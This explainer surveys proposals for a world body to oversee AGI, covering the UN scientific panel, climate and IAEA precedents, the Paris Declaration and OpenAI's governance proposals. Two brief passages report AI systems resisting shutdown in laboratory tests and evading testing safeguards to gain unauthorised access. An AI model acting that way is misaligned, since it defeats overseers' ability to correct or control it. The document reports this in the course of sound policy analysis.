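# A World Council on AI: Proposals for a Global Body to Oversee AGI

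## What a world AI body would do, and what it is meant to prevent

A World Council on AI would be an international institution that oversees artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do. No such council exists. The term covers a family of proposals, most of which use other names, for a global body that would stop states and companies from racing to build AGI and stop a few of them from keeping it for themselves. The Millennium Project, a non-profit network that studies the future, notes in *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* that nuclear energy and civil aviation each have their own international regime, while AGI has none.

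### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) counts a system as AGI only if it has human-level ability, can edit its own code and acts autonomously. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Jerome Glenn, the Project's chief executive, describes an early stage of AGI, which some people think AI has already reached, and a middle stage, perhaps two to five years away, in which a system rewrites its own code and improves itself. Superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would come after that. A treaty whose duties begin "at AGI" would therefore bind developers now under one definition and only years from now under another.

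A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Models lose this status quickly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observed that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A frontier state is one whose territory hosts the developers of such models, currently mainly the United States and China. Compute is the computing power that trains or runs AI, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Many proposals for controlling AI begin with compute, because large data centres are easier to find than code or ideas and a few countries dominate the chip supply chain.

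An arms race is a contest in which each side speeds up or takes more risk because it fears the other will get there first. The AI industry is an example. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed. A company that would like to slow down must weigh the danger of its own next model against the likelihood that a competitor will build a similar one anyway.

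A monopoly here means control of the most advanced AI by a single company, state or small group. The closest historical case is the United States' sole possession of nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

Hoarding means keeping advanced models, chips or the gains from them out of others' reach, whether or not the holder uses them. When Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023, export controls by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands prevented the sale of certain AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. These controls fit the definition whatever their motive, but Ho and colleagues listed them as an existing example of international AI governance, under the heading of control over inputs. Whether a country sees a restriction as hoarding or as safety policy depends a good deal on whether it imposes the restriction or is subject to it.

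### Why the two aims conflict

Spreading an AI capability weakens a monopoly but may add competitors to the race. Suppose one company has a model a year ahead of everyone else's. If it publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run the model (an open-weight release), its monopoly ends immediately, and both its competitors and anyone who wants to misuse the model can start from its position. If governments instead forbid the release and limit chip sales, fewer parties can race, but the company keeps its lead and the excluded countries depend on it.

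Ho and colleagues charted eight possible functions of an international body against its possible objectives, and found none that clearly served both to spread beneficial technology and to manage geopolitical risk. They judged that distributing AI would spread the technology but only "maybe" help to manage the risk, while monitoring compliance and controlling inputs would help to manage the risk but do nothing to spread the technology. These are the judgements of eleven researchers and aren't based on measurements, but they suggest that a body with both aims would need at least two kinds of power and a rule for when they conflict.

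Restriction also becomes less effective over time. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. If a model is dangerous because of what it can do, restriction only delays the danger, even though better models will exist by then.

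One way to reconcile the aims is a bargain that Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, trace to Stafford and Trager. A party with a clear lead can share the technology with those behind in return for their promise not to race. The leader keeps its lead, and the others get access they could not soon have won for themselves. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard effect". It depends on the followers being far behind, because sharing the technology with a close follower could make it a contender. The bargain therefore looks much weaker between the United States and China than between either of them and a country with no frontier developer.

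Ho and colleagues also considered a neutral coalition with advanced AI of its own, so that states would lose less by falling behind. They acknowledged that a system powerful enough to defend countries against dangerous AI would itself be exceptionally dangerous if someone copied or stole it. Howard, in a critique included in Maas and Villalobos's review, objects to central control over access, arguing that it would favour laboratories that are already powerful and malicious actors willing to steal models.

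### What powers a body could have

Two classifications from 2023 still provide much of the vocabulary for these proposals. Ho and colleagues grouped eight functions into four model institutions: a scientific commission, a standards and monitoring organisation, a partnership to provide access, and a joint safety research project. Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models, each with its precedents. The functions can be roughly ordered from those that require little of states to those that would transfer real authority to an international body.

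The weakest function of a world AI body is to assess evidence, and the next is to convene states to negotiate. Neither obliges a government to change anything. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses evidence for climate science. In the assessment that Ho and colleagues cite, 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers. The UN now has a scientific panel for AI as well. It also convened states for its Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, which the European Union, in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), called the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on AI governance.

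Setting standards goes further, since a standard specifies what developers and regulators should do, even if compliance is voluntary. The Financial Action Task Force writes rules against money laundering, and many non-member states have adopted them because they see it as in their interest. The difficulty for AI is that international standards take a long time to write, and the models they cover may be obsolete before the text is final.

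Inspection can be more or less intrusive. States might report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An organisation might review whether national regulators do their job, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. Or inspectors might visit large data centres. This would partly resemble nuclear safeguards, which use accounting and inspections to check that no one diverts nuclear material to weapons. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive.

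A licensing body could refuse permission before an AI system is trained or deployed. The campaign group PauseAI has proposed an agency whose approval would be required for deployments and for training runs above a certain size. Trager and colleagues instead propose that an international organisation certify whole countries, and that its members put up trade barriers against countries without a certificate. National regulators would inspect companies, which should make trade secrets less likely to leak.

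Distributing benefits is hard to place on the ladder, because it requires rich states to give up money and technology more than sovereignty. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, negotiates bulk purchases for low-income countries. A similar body for AI could negotiate access to models or pay for infrastructure. It would also have some leverage, because it could withhold these benefits from states that refuse the safety rules.

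The most powerful version of the body would own and build the technology itself. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a mild precedent because it has no exclusive right to do particle physics. Some proposals are far stricter. Under Miotti's plan for a Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a single international facility would develop advanced AI, and a global moratorium would bar everyone else from AI development above a set amount of compute. This would end the race to build AGI by giving the facility a monopoly.

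### How the idea reached the UN

The current wave of proposals began in spring 2023, when three of OpenAI's co-founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, to govern superintelligence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Elders, a group of former world leaders, asked for a treaty to create an International AI Safety Agency. In September 2024, a UN advisory body published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which discussed an international AI agency under a heading phrased as a question. That autumn, Christoph (2024) proposed a UN treaty body specifically for AGI in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization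 (IAIGO)*. At a 2024 meeting in Seoul, the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly called for a panel of AGI experts, whose report came out on 28 May 2025.

The Council has no power to decide anything. Its members are former presidents of the Assembly, and in April 2025 it was still hoping for observer status there, according to the declaration in the United Nations' *Letter dated 22 April 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025). Its expert panel carried more weight. Glenn chaired the panel, and the other eight members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Lan Xue of China, and Villalobos, co-author of the 2023 review of institutions. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) says the panel defined AGI as systems that match or surpass human intelligence across a broad range of tasks,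 and thought such systems could emerge within this decade.

*Governance of the transition to AGI*, on David Wood's blog dw2 (2025), quotes the report at length. The panel described a "competitive rush to develop AGI without adequate safety measures" and listed six outcomes to prevent, including loss of human control, new weapons of mass destruction, and the loss of AGI's benefits. It also feared that AGI in a few hands could create "global monopolies over intelligence, innovation, and industrial production".

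The panel asked for a General Assembly session on AGI to consider four measures:

- a global observatory to track progress and warn governments early;
- an international system to certify AGI as secure and trustworthy;
- a UN framework convention with risk tiers, red lines on development and fair distribution of benefits;
- a feasibility study on a UN agency for AGI.

These reach most of the way up the ladder, and the convention's possible tools include licensing and even joint research facilities. The panel was cautious about the agency itself and asked for a study, because it considered AGI far more complex to govern than nuclear energy. Glenn has been more hopeful about the politics. In *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), written for the Club of Rome, he argued that shared fear of a nuclear race led to agreements to manage it, and that fear of an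 AGI race should do the same. A year after the report, though, his slides for the Council still listed the special session and the feasibility study as matters for discussion.

Before the panel met, the Millennium Project had put the question of design to a wider group. From 15 November to 31 December 2023 it ran a Real-Time Delphi, a survey whose participants can read one another's comments and revise their answers until the deadline. Some 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and about two thirds answered at least one question. They rated five models of governance separately:

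| Model | Share rating its effectiveness high or very high |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and other groups, working with narrow AI systems that carry out its rules | 51% |
| A UN AGI agency that leaves some functions to existing UN and trade bodies | 47% |
| Decentralised AGI that no one owns, built by many developers | 45% |
| The most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for treaty members | 42% |
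| A UN AI agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI | 41% |

The Project recruited participants largely through its own network, so the figures are weak evidence of wider public opinion. Even within this group, no model stood out. Two nearly opposite models, AGI without an owner and chips under international supervision, came within three points of each other. Participants agreed more on some specific safeguards. Seventy percent gave a score of nine or ten out of ten to the ability to turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules, but only 29% scored continuous auditing through software inside the AGI that highly.

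Governments have since taken up the idea of a new body. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider one that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which duties or limits begin to apply. The countries with the most AI to regulate mostly did not sign. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories.

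Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to establish independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will be in office when the deadline arrives.

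### Six views of what should come next

Most of the disagreement is about how strong global oversight should be and whether a single institution should carry it out. For people who put access to AI first, one candidate is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative. Opponents of a central body prefer national rules, company commitments and existing forums. Such arrangements can involve little oversight. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) objects that the accord AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Proposals vary within each view, and the table gives the typical form.

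| View | Main functions | Precedent | Membership | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence and talks before powers | Assess evidence, convene states | IPCC and the UN climate talks | All UN members | None beyond publicity and diplomatic pressure |
| An inspection agency | Set standards, inspect, sometimes license | IAEA | Broad, but of little use without the frontier states | Referral to the UN Security Council, or trade barriers |
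| A treaty that bans superintelligence | Prohibit development past a limit, inspect | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | Frontier states first, then all others | Trade and chip restrictions; force in the strictest versions |
| One jointly owned AGI project | Own and build, share the results | CERN; the international atomic authority proposed in 1946 | Founding states, with others joining later | Exclusion from the project; enforcement against outside projects where it has a monopoly |
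| A body that spreads access | Distribute benefits, train people, provide compute | Gavi; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Open to all, with poorer states the main beneficiaries | Loss of access, if access carries conditions |
| No central body | National regulation, industry standards, agreements among small groups | The G7, the OECD and technical standards bodies | Varies from one arrangement to the next | National penalties and export controls; none for voluntary pledges |

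## First view: shared evidence and talks before powers, as with climate

Under the least demanding of the six views, a world body would start with only the two weakest functions, assessing evidence and convening states. Limits, inspections and penalties would come later, once enough states wanted them. Governments have followed this sequence on climate change since 1988, and the UN has now begun to follow it on AI.

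### Why start without powers?

A government that limits its own AI developers gives up income and perhaps a military advantage. It is unlikely to do so for a danger it doesn't believe in, and it has few neutral sources of evidence. The companies know most about their own models, but they also sell them. An assessment by the US or Chinese government would persuade few officials in the other country. Scientists from every region, working together and answering to no government, might produce an account that both governments could accept.

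The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's new expert body, found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Without a shared assessment, their diplomats would have to negotiate limits on systems they know mainly from the developers' descriptions.

Another argument is that a forum open to every state gives later rules more legitimacy. A few governments could write rules faster than 193 could, but the other states would have less reason to comply with rules they had no say in. Their compliance matters because a developer can build a data centre or publish an open-weight model in almost any country. Membership also carries so few obligations that rivals can take part long before they trust each other enough to admit inspectors.

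### How the climate bodies work

Climate diplomacy has separate institutions for science and for negotiation. The IPCC, which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded in 1988, handles the science. It reviews published research and does none of its own. For each assessment, its member governments agree on an outline and nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists picks the authors. The authors draft long chapters and a short summary for policymakers. Outside experts and then governments comment on the chapters.

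Government delegates then meet the authors, usually for about a week, and go through the summary line by line. Delegates propose changes to each sentence, and the chair moves on only when nobody objects. The authors check that the new wording still matches the chapters. Governments can therefore soften or delete a finding, but they can't insert one that the chapters don't support. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, not line by line.

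This procedure makes it hard for governments to disown the summary. When the 2021 summary described human influence on the climate as "unequivocal", oil exporters and sinking island states had both agreed to the word. But the procedure takes time, and sometimes content is lost. The latest full assessment took about eight years, from 2015 to 2023. In 2014, delegates removed figures showing emissions by countries' income level from one summary, because the figures had implications for who should pay for emissions cuts. The material stayed in the underlying report, which far fewer people read.

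The negotiations take place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments adopted in 1992, two years after the IPCC's first assessment. A framework convention is a treaty in which states agree on a goal and a procedure and leave most hard commitments to later agreements. The climate convention set the aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate, required countries to report their emissions and created an annual conference. It also set industrialised countries a non-binding goal of returning their emissions to 1990 levels.

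The binding targets came in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, over 2008 to 2012. A country that missed its target would have to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. Developing countries, including China, had no targets. This was a large part of why the US Senate opposed the protocol, which the United States signed but never ratified.

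The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the attempt to assign targets. Each country writes its own pledge and must submit a new one every five years, which should be more ambitious than the last. Countries must also report on their progress, but they have no legal duty to achieve what they pledged. The committee that deals with lapses must be, in the treaty's words, "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

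### What the climate treaties achieved

| Treaty | Main duty | Participation at its widest | Refusals and withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention (1992) | Report emissions, keep negotiating | 198 parties | President Trump ordered US withdrawal in January 2026 |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Binding targets for industrialised countries | 192 parties | The United States never ratified; Canada left in 2012 |
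| Paris Agreement (2015) | Self-chosen pledges, regular reports | 195 parties | The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026 |

Nearly every state has joined the climate treaties, but emissions have kept rising. The Global Carbon Project estimates that the world emitted between 22 and 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1992 and about 38 billion in 2025, an increase of roughly two thirds. The countries that remained bound by their Kyoto targets met them as a group, helped by the collapse of Soviet-era heavy industry, which had cut emissions before anyone signed the protocol. China's emissions, meanwhile, more than quadrupled after 1992. Kyoto's second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, did not enter into force until the last day of that period.

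Emissions might have risen further without the treaties. When governments signed the Paris Agreement, the UN Environment Programme projected 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. In 2025 it projected 2.8°C under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept all their pledges. Cheaper solar and wind power account for some of the improvement, but their effect is hard to separate from that of diplomacy because national climate policies helped lower their cost.

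The climate record supports only part of the case for starting with evidence. Governments accepted the basic science early, which helped them agree on a convention, but they disagreed for decades about who should bear the cost. If the United States and China shared a view of AI's dangers, each could still want the other to slow down first. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals achieved far more, but it was backed by trade restrictions.

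### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

The UN's two AI bodies divide their work in a similar way. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) credit the 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity* with helping to bring both about. The General Assembly created them without a vote in August 2025, through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

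The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. The current co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and the journalist Maria Ressa of the Philippines. The Panel must produce an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, and may publish briefs on single topics in between.

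Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the Panel's reports do not need government approval. The members had full discretion over the first one and required only broad consensus among themselves. This makes an annual report feasible, which is an advantage when the subject changes so quickly. But because no government has endorsed the findings, a minister who dislikes them can dismiss them as the opinion of 40 experts.

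The United States has already rejected the Panel. The Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the Panel's members, whom the Secretary-General had chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Inquirer Plus reported that the US representative said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. She also complained that the selection lacked transparency. The Panel has no authority over AI, and it has two American and two Chinese members. If the United States objects to this body on grounds of sovereignty, it would presumably object more strongly to one that could inspect data centres.

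The Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. Some of the findings bear directly on whether a world body is needed:

- The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.
- The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.
- Nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and in laboratory tests some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
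- More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they are fragmented and rarely measure their own effects.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may be too late by the time it is clear. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The Panel could not draw confident conclusions about AI's effect on jobs, how much it helps non-state groups make biological weapons, or which governance measures work.

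The Assembly restricted both new bodies to non-military matters, although military matters may be where rivals most need shared facts. The Panel therefore did not assess military AI or autonomous weapons, and it treated the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse as outside its remit. Its report offers little to reassure a state that is racing because it fears an adversary's weapons.

The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Companies, researchers and civil society attend alongside governments. The first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Guterres opened it by calling for a global system of AI governance, and announced initiatives on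 child safety, training, funding and environmental transparency. The formal outcome of each Dialogue is a non-binding summary by its two co-chairs.

The second Dialogue could produce a little more. It will meet in New York in May 2027, with a new annual report to draw on, according to the UN's page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to reach "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. These will then feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology, during the UN General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly decided to use that review to consider whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue on their present terms.

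### The Paris Declaration

Smaller groups can move faster than the whole UN. On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, in person and by video. They produced a declaration in a single day, although it builds on earlier promises such as those that companies made at the Seoul summit of 2024. The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has three commitments:

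1. **Common evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers will create a shared framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and set up a public repository.
2. **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise the need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage.
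3. **Early warning.** The signatories will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation.

The shutdown promise is specific, and it covers models that the public never sees. Much of the rest leaves room for discretion. Developers need to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". National authorities set or recognise the safety standards, and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. Like the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the text lists verification among the urgent priorities, but it assigns nobody to carry it out. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the declaration contains no shared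 limits on risk.

The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch version, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. The declaration is still open to new endorsements, which may explain the extra countries.

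Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The Chinese developers made no promises in Paris. Anthropic and OpenAI did, but the US government has not endorsed those promises, and the declaration does not oblige it to enforce them.

### A framework convention for AI

A more ambitious proposal would copy the climate treaties' structure but try to avoid their delays. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a treaty to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks and make legitimate decisions about its future. A conference of the parties would negotiate protocols on particular subjects. States could sign each protocol separately, so a dispute about, say, sharing income from AI would not hold up an agreement on safety.

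Cass-Beggs and colleagues would put safety first, arguing that the possible harm is enormous, that it could arrive within a few years, and that every society has an interest in avoiding it. Their safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers.

| Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions; each state regulates as it wishes |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
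| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safety measures exist |

Five institutions would run the scheme. A council would make political decisions, such as where the tiers begin, on the advice of a scientific commission. An agency would set standards and monitor compliance, the laboratory would do the work too risky for anyone else, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. A treaty that starts like the climate convention would acquire most of the powers proposed under the other views, including inspection, prohibition and a joint project.

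The tiers have the advantage of adjusting to events. If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, most systems would need only light regulation. If capabilities grew quickly and control methods did not, many systems would move into the upper tiers, and even the joint laboratory would hold back. Deciding which tier a system belongs in is difficult. Nuclear regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 per year for each plant, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are at an early stage. They would base decisions on the most cautious estimates within a reasonable range when scientists disagree. States would then have a strong incentive to dispute which estimates count as reasonable.

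The plan also would not require states to agree on the facts first. Its proponents say states may have to act before anyone fully understands the risks. They would let a core group adopt the safety protocol and extend it to all countries later. This would save years, but the core group would be of little use without the frontier states.

### Is this route too slow?

Climate diplomacy took 20 years to get from the founding of the IPCC to the first year covered by Kyoto's targets. Governments are unlikely to have that long with AI. The General Assembly's review of the Panel and the Dialogue cannot begin until September 2027, about 14 months after the first report. If the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete kept growing at the rate the Panel cited, it would by then be between four and eleven times what it was in July 2026. The review would decide only the two bodies' terms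 of reference, and any treaty would still have to be negotiated and ratified.

The people who run the UN process know this. At the launch of the first report, Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped get both bodies created, told Stokel-Walker that recent events were unlikely to change anything material at the UN in the short run.

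Defenders of the gradual route reply that nobody has agreed to a quicker one. Neither frontier state signed the September call for a body with powers to verify compliance, and neither signed in Paris. A treaty with inspections and penalties would protect no one if the states with the frontier developers stayed outside it, even if it might be better in theory.

This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that states would readily agree to a strong treaty. It is a weaker defence of the UN process, because the United States opposes that too. Most of the world has agreed to talks without powers, but the consent that would slow the race is missing. The same thing happened with climate change, where the United States, the largest historical emitter, stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol and has left the Paris Agreement twice.

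A standing forum makes it easier for a reluctant state to return. The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement within a month of President Biden taking office in January 2021, because the treaty, the reporting rules and the annual conference were all still in place. A future US administration that wanted limits on AI could likewise save time if the scientific panel had already published several years of reports and diplomats had agreed on some definitions.

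In the meantime, the UN could also do useful work without threatening any country's sovereignty. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggested to Stokel-Walker that it should concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them, so that each country need not build its own monitoring system. Governments can also go further before the review, since any member can put a resolution to the General Assembly at any time. The United States introduced the Assembly's first resolution on AI, but Oweke described persuading Washington to give the UN a larger role now as "an extremely uphill task".

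## Second view: an inspection agency, as with nuclear energy

Talks alone leave each government guessing what its rivals' developers are doing. Supporters of an inspection agency want a world body to set safety standards for the most advanced AI and check whether states or companies meet them. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its powers are more limited than the comparison often implies, and those of several proposed AI agencies would be more limited still.

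### What the IAEA may do

Under its Statute, the IAEA helps countries use nuclear energy by arranging supplies of material and equipment and by training scientists. It also runs the safeguards against diverting the material to weapons.

Under its Statute, the IAEA can apply safeguards only to projects it has assisted, or to other activities if the states concerned ask for them. Once a state has agreed, the agency has broad powers. It may examine the design of a reactor, require operating records and approve the way a plant reprocesses spent fuel. Inspectors have "access at all times to all places and data" they need to account for nuclear material, and to anyone who works with it. Officials of the host state may accompany the inspectors if they don't delay the inspection.

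Inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does nothing, the agency can stop assisting it, ask for materials back and suspend its membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and its five permanent members each have a veto.

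### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Few states would accept such inspections without getting something in return. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) may keep them but not pass them on. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. In exchange, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All but a handful of states have joined.

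Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and reports every change. Inspectors compare these records with what they find, take samples, and install seals and cameras. The IAEA counts eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so it designs its checks to detect the loss of that much. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret programme alongside its declared one. The agency responded in 1997, 40 years after its founding, with the Additional Protocol, which also gives inspectors access to undeclared sites. Signing it is voluntary, though more than 140 states have brought it into force.

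The five recognised nuclear powers are exempt from most of this, so inspectors mainly check countries that do not have nuclear weapons. The five have opened some civilian plants to inspectors, but they choose which ones.

The IAEA's record reflects that design. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Nine have them today. American security guarantees to allies are part of the reason, but the treaty and the inspections probably helped. They did much less to slow the arms race between states that already had nuclear weapons. The number of warheads worldwide rose from about 38,000 in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986. It has since fallen to around 12,000, mostly through agreements between Washington and Moscow in which the IAEA had no part.

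The nuclear regime thus limited the spread of a technology while writing into law the privileges of the countries that had it first. A close copy for AI would inspect countries that have no frontier developers and exempt the United States and China. An AI agency meant to stop a race or prevent a monopoly would have to change the most important part of the model, this exemption, and inspect the leading countries too.

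### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, is the best-known proposal of this kind for AI. It proposed an international authority to oversee every project above a certain threshold of capability or resources such as compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deploys a model. No country would be exempt. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need a licence or an audit.

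The three founders wanted the agency to focus on existential risk and leave matters such as what an AI may say to individual countries. They expected it to arrive in stages, with companies voluntarily adopting parts of the future rules before individual countries put them into practice. They also suggested that the agency could back an agreement to limit how much frontier capabilities grow each year.

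OpenAI's later proposals cite the same precedent but describe a weaker body. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, Altman said the world may need "something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*. NDTV reported that he warned that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". Coordination could mean much less than inspection, and he gave few details beyond the need to respond rapidly to changing circumstances.

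In May, hours before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a US-led body with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he suggested linking the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with other countries' AI safety institutes. This would be quick, since many of the institutes already exist. But they are national bodies that test models, and linking them would not give any of them the right to enter another country's data centres. The White House did not immediately comment, and its officials had indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

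Altman's next proposal was closer to the nuclear bargain. In an article for the *Financial Times* on 1 July, he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) adds that he wanted the forum to govern AI companies and protect them from commercial pressure to race.

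Like the NPT, this proposal offers technology in return for compliance. But it has no equivalent of the NPT's promise to disarm, so the leading companies and their government would not have to give up their lead. Other countries would have to trust Washington to keep supplying the technology. SiliconANGLE reports that in June a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

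The standards would probably start out American too. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as groundwork for a US-led global framework. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges governments to accept the companies' offer of common standards, but only if the standards are enforceable and governments and civil society help write them.

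### The Call for Control

In September 2026, a group of governments made a proposal of their own. Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, after several incidents in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

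1. **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation.
2. **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise.
3. **UN member states** should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

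The third demand is cautiously worded, since enabling verification could mean sending inspectors or publishing test methods for national regulators to use. The Call does not mention penalties, set a deadline or specify the thresholds. The first demand sounds firmer, but the signatories addressed it to companies, and only governments can make testing mandatory.

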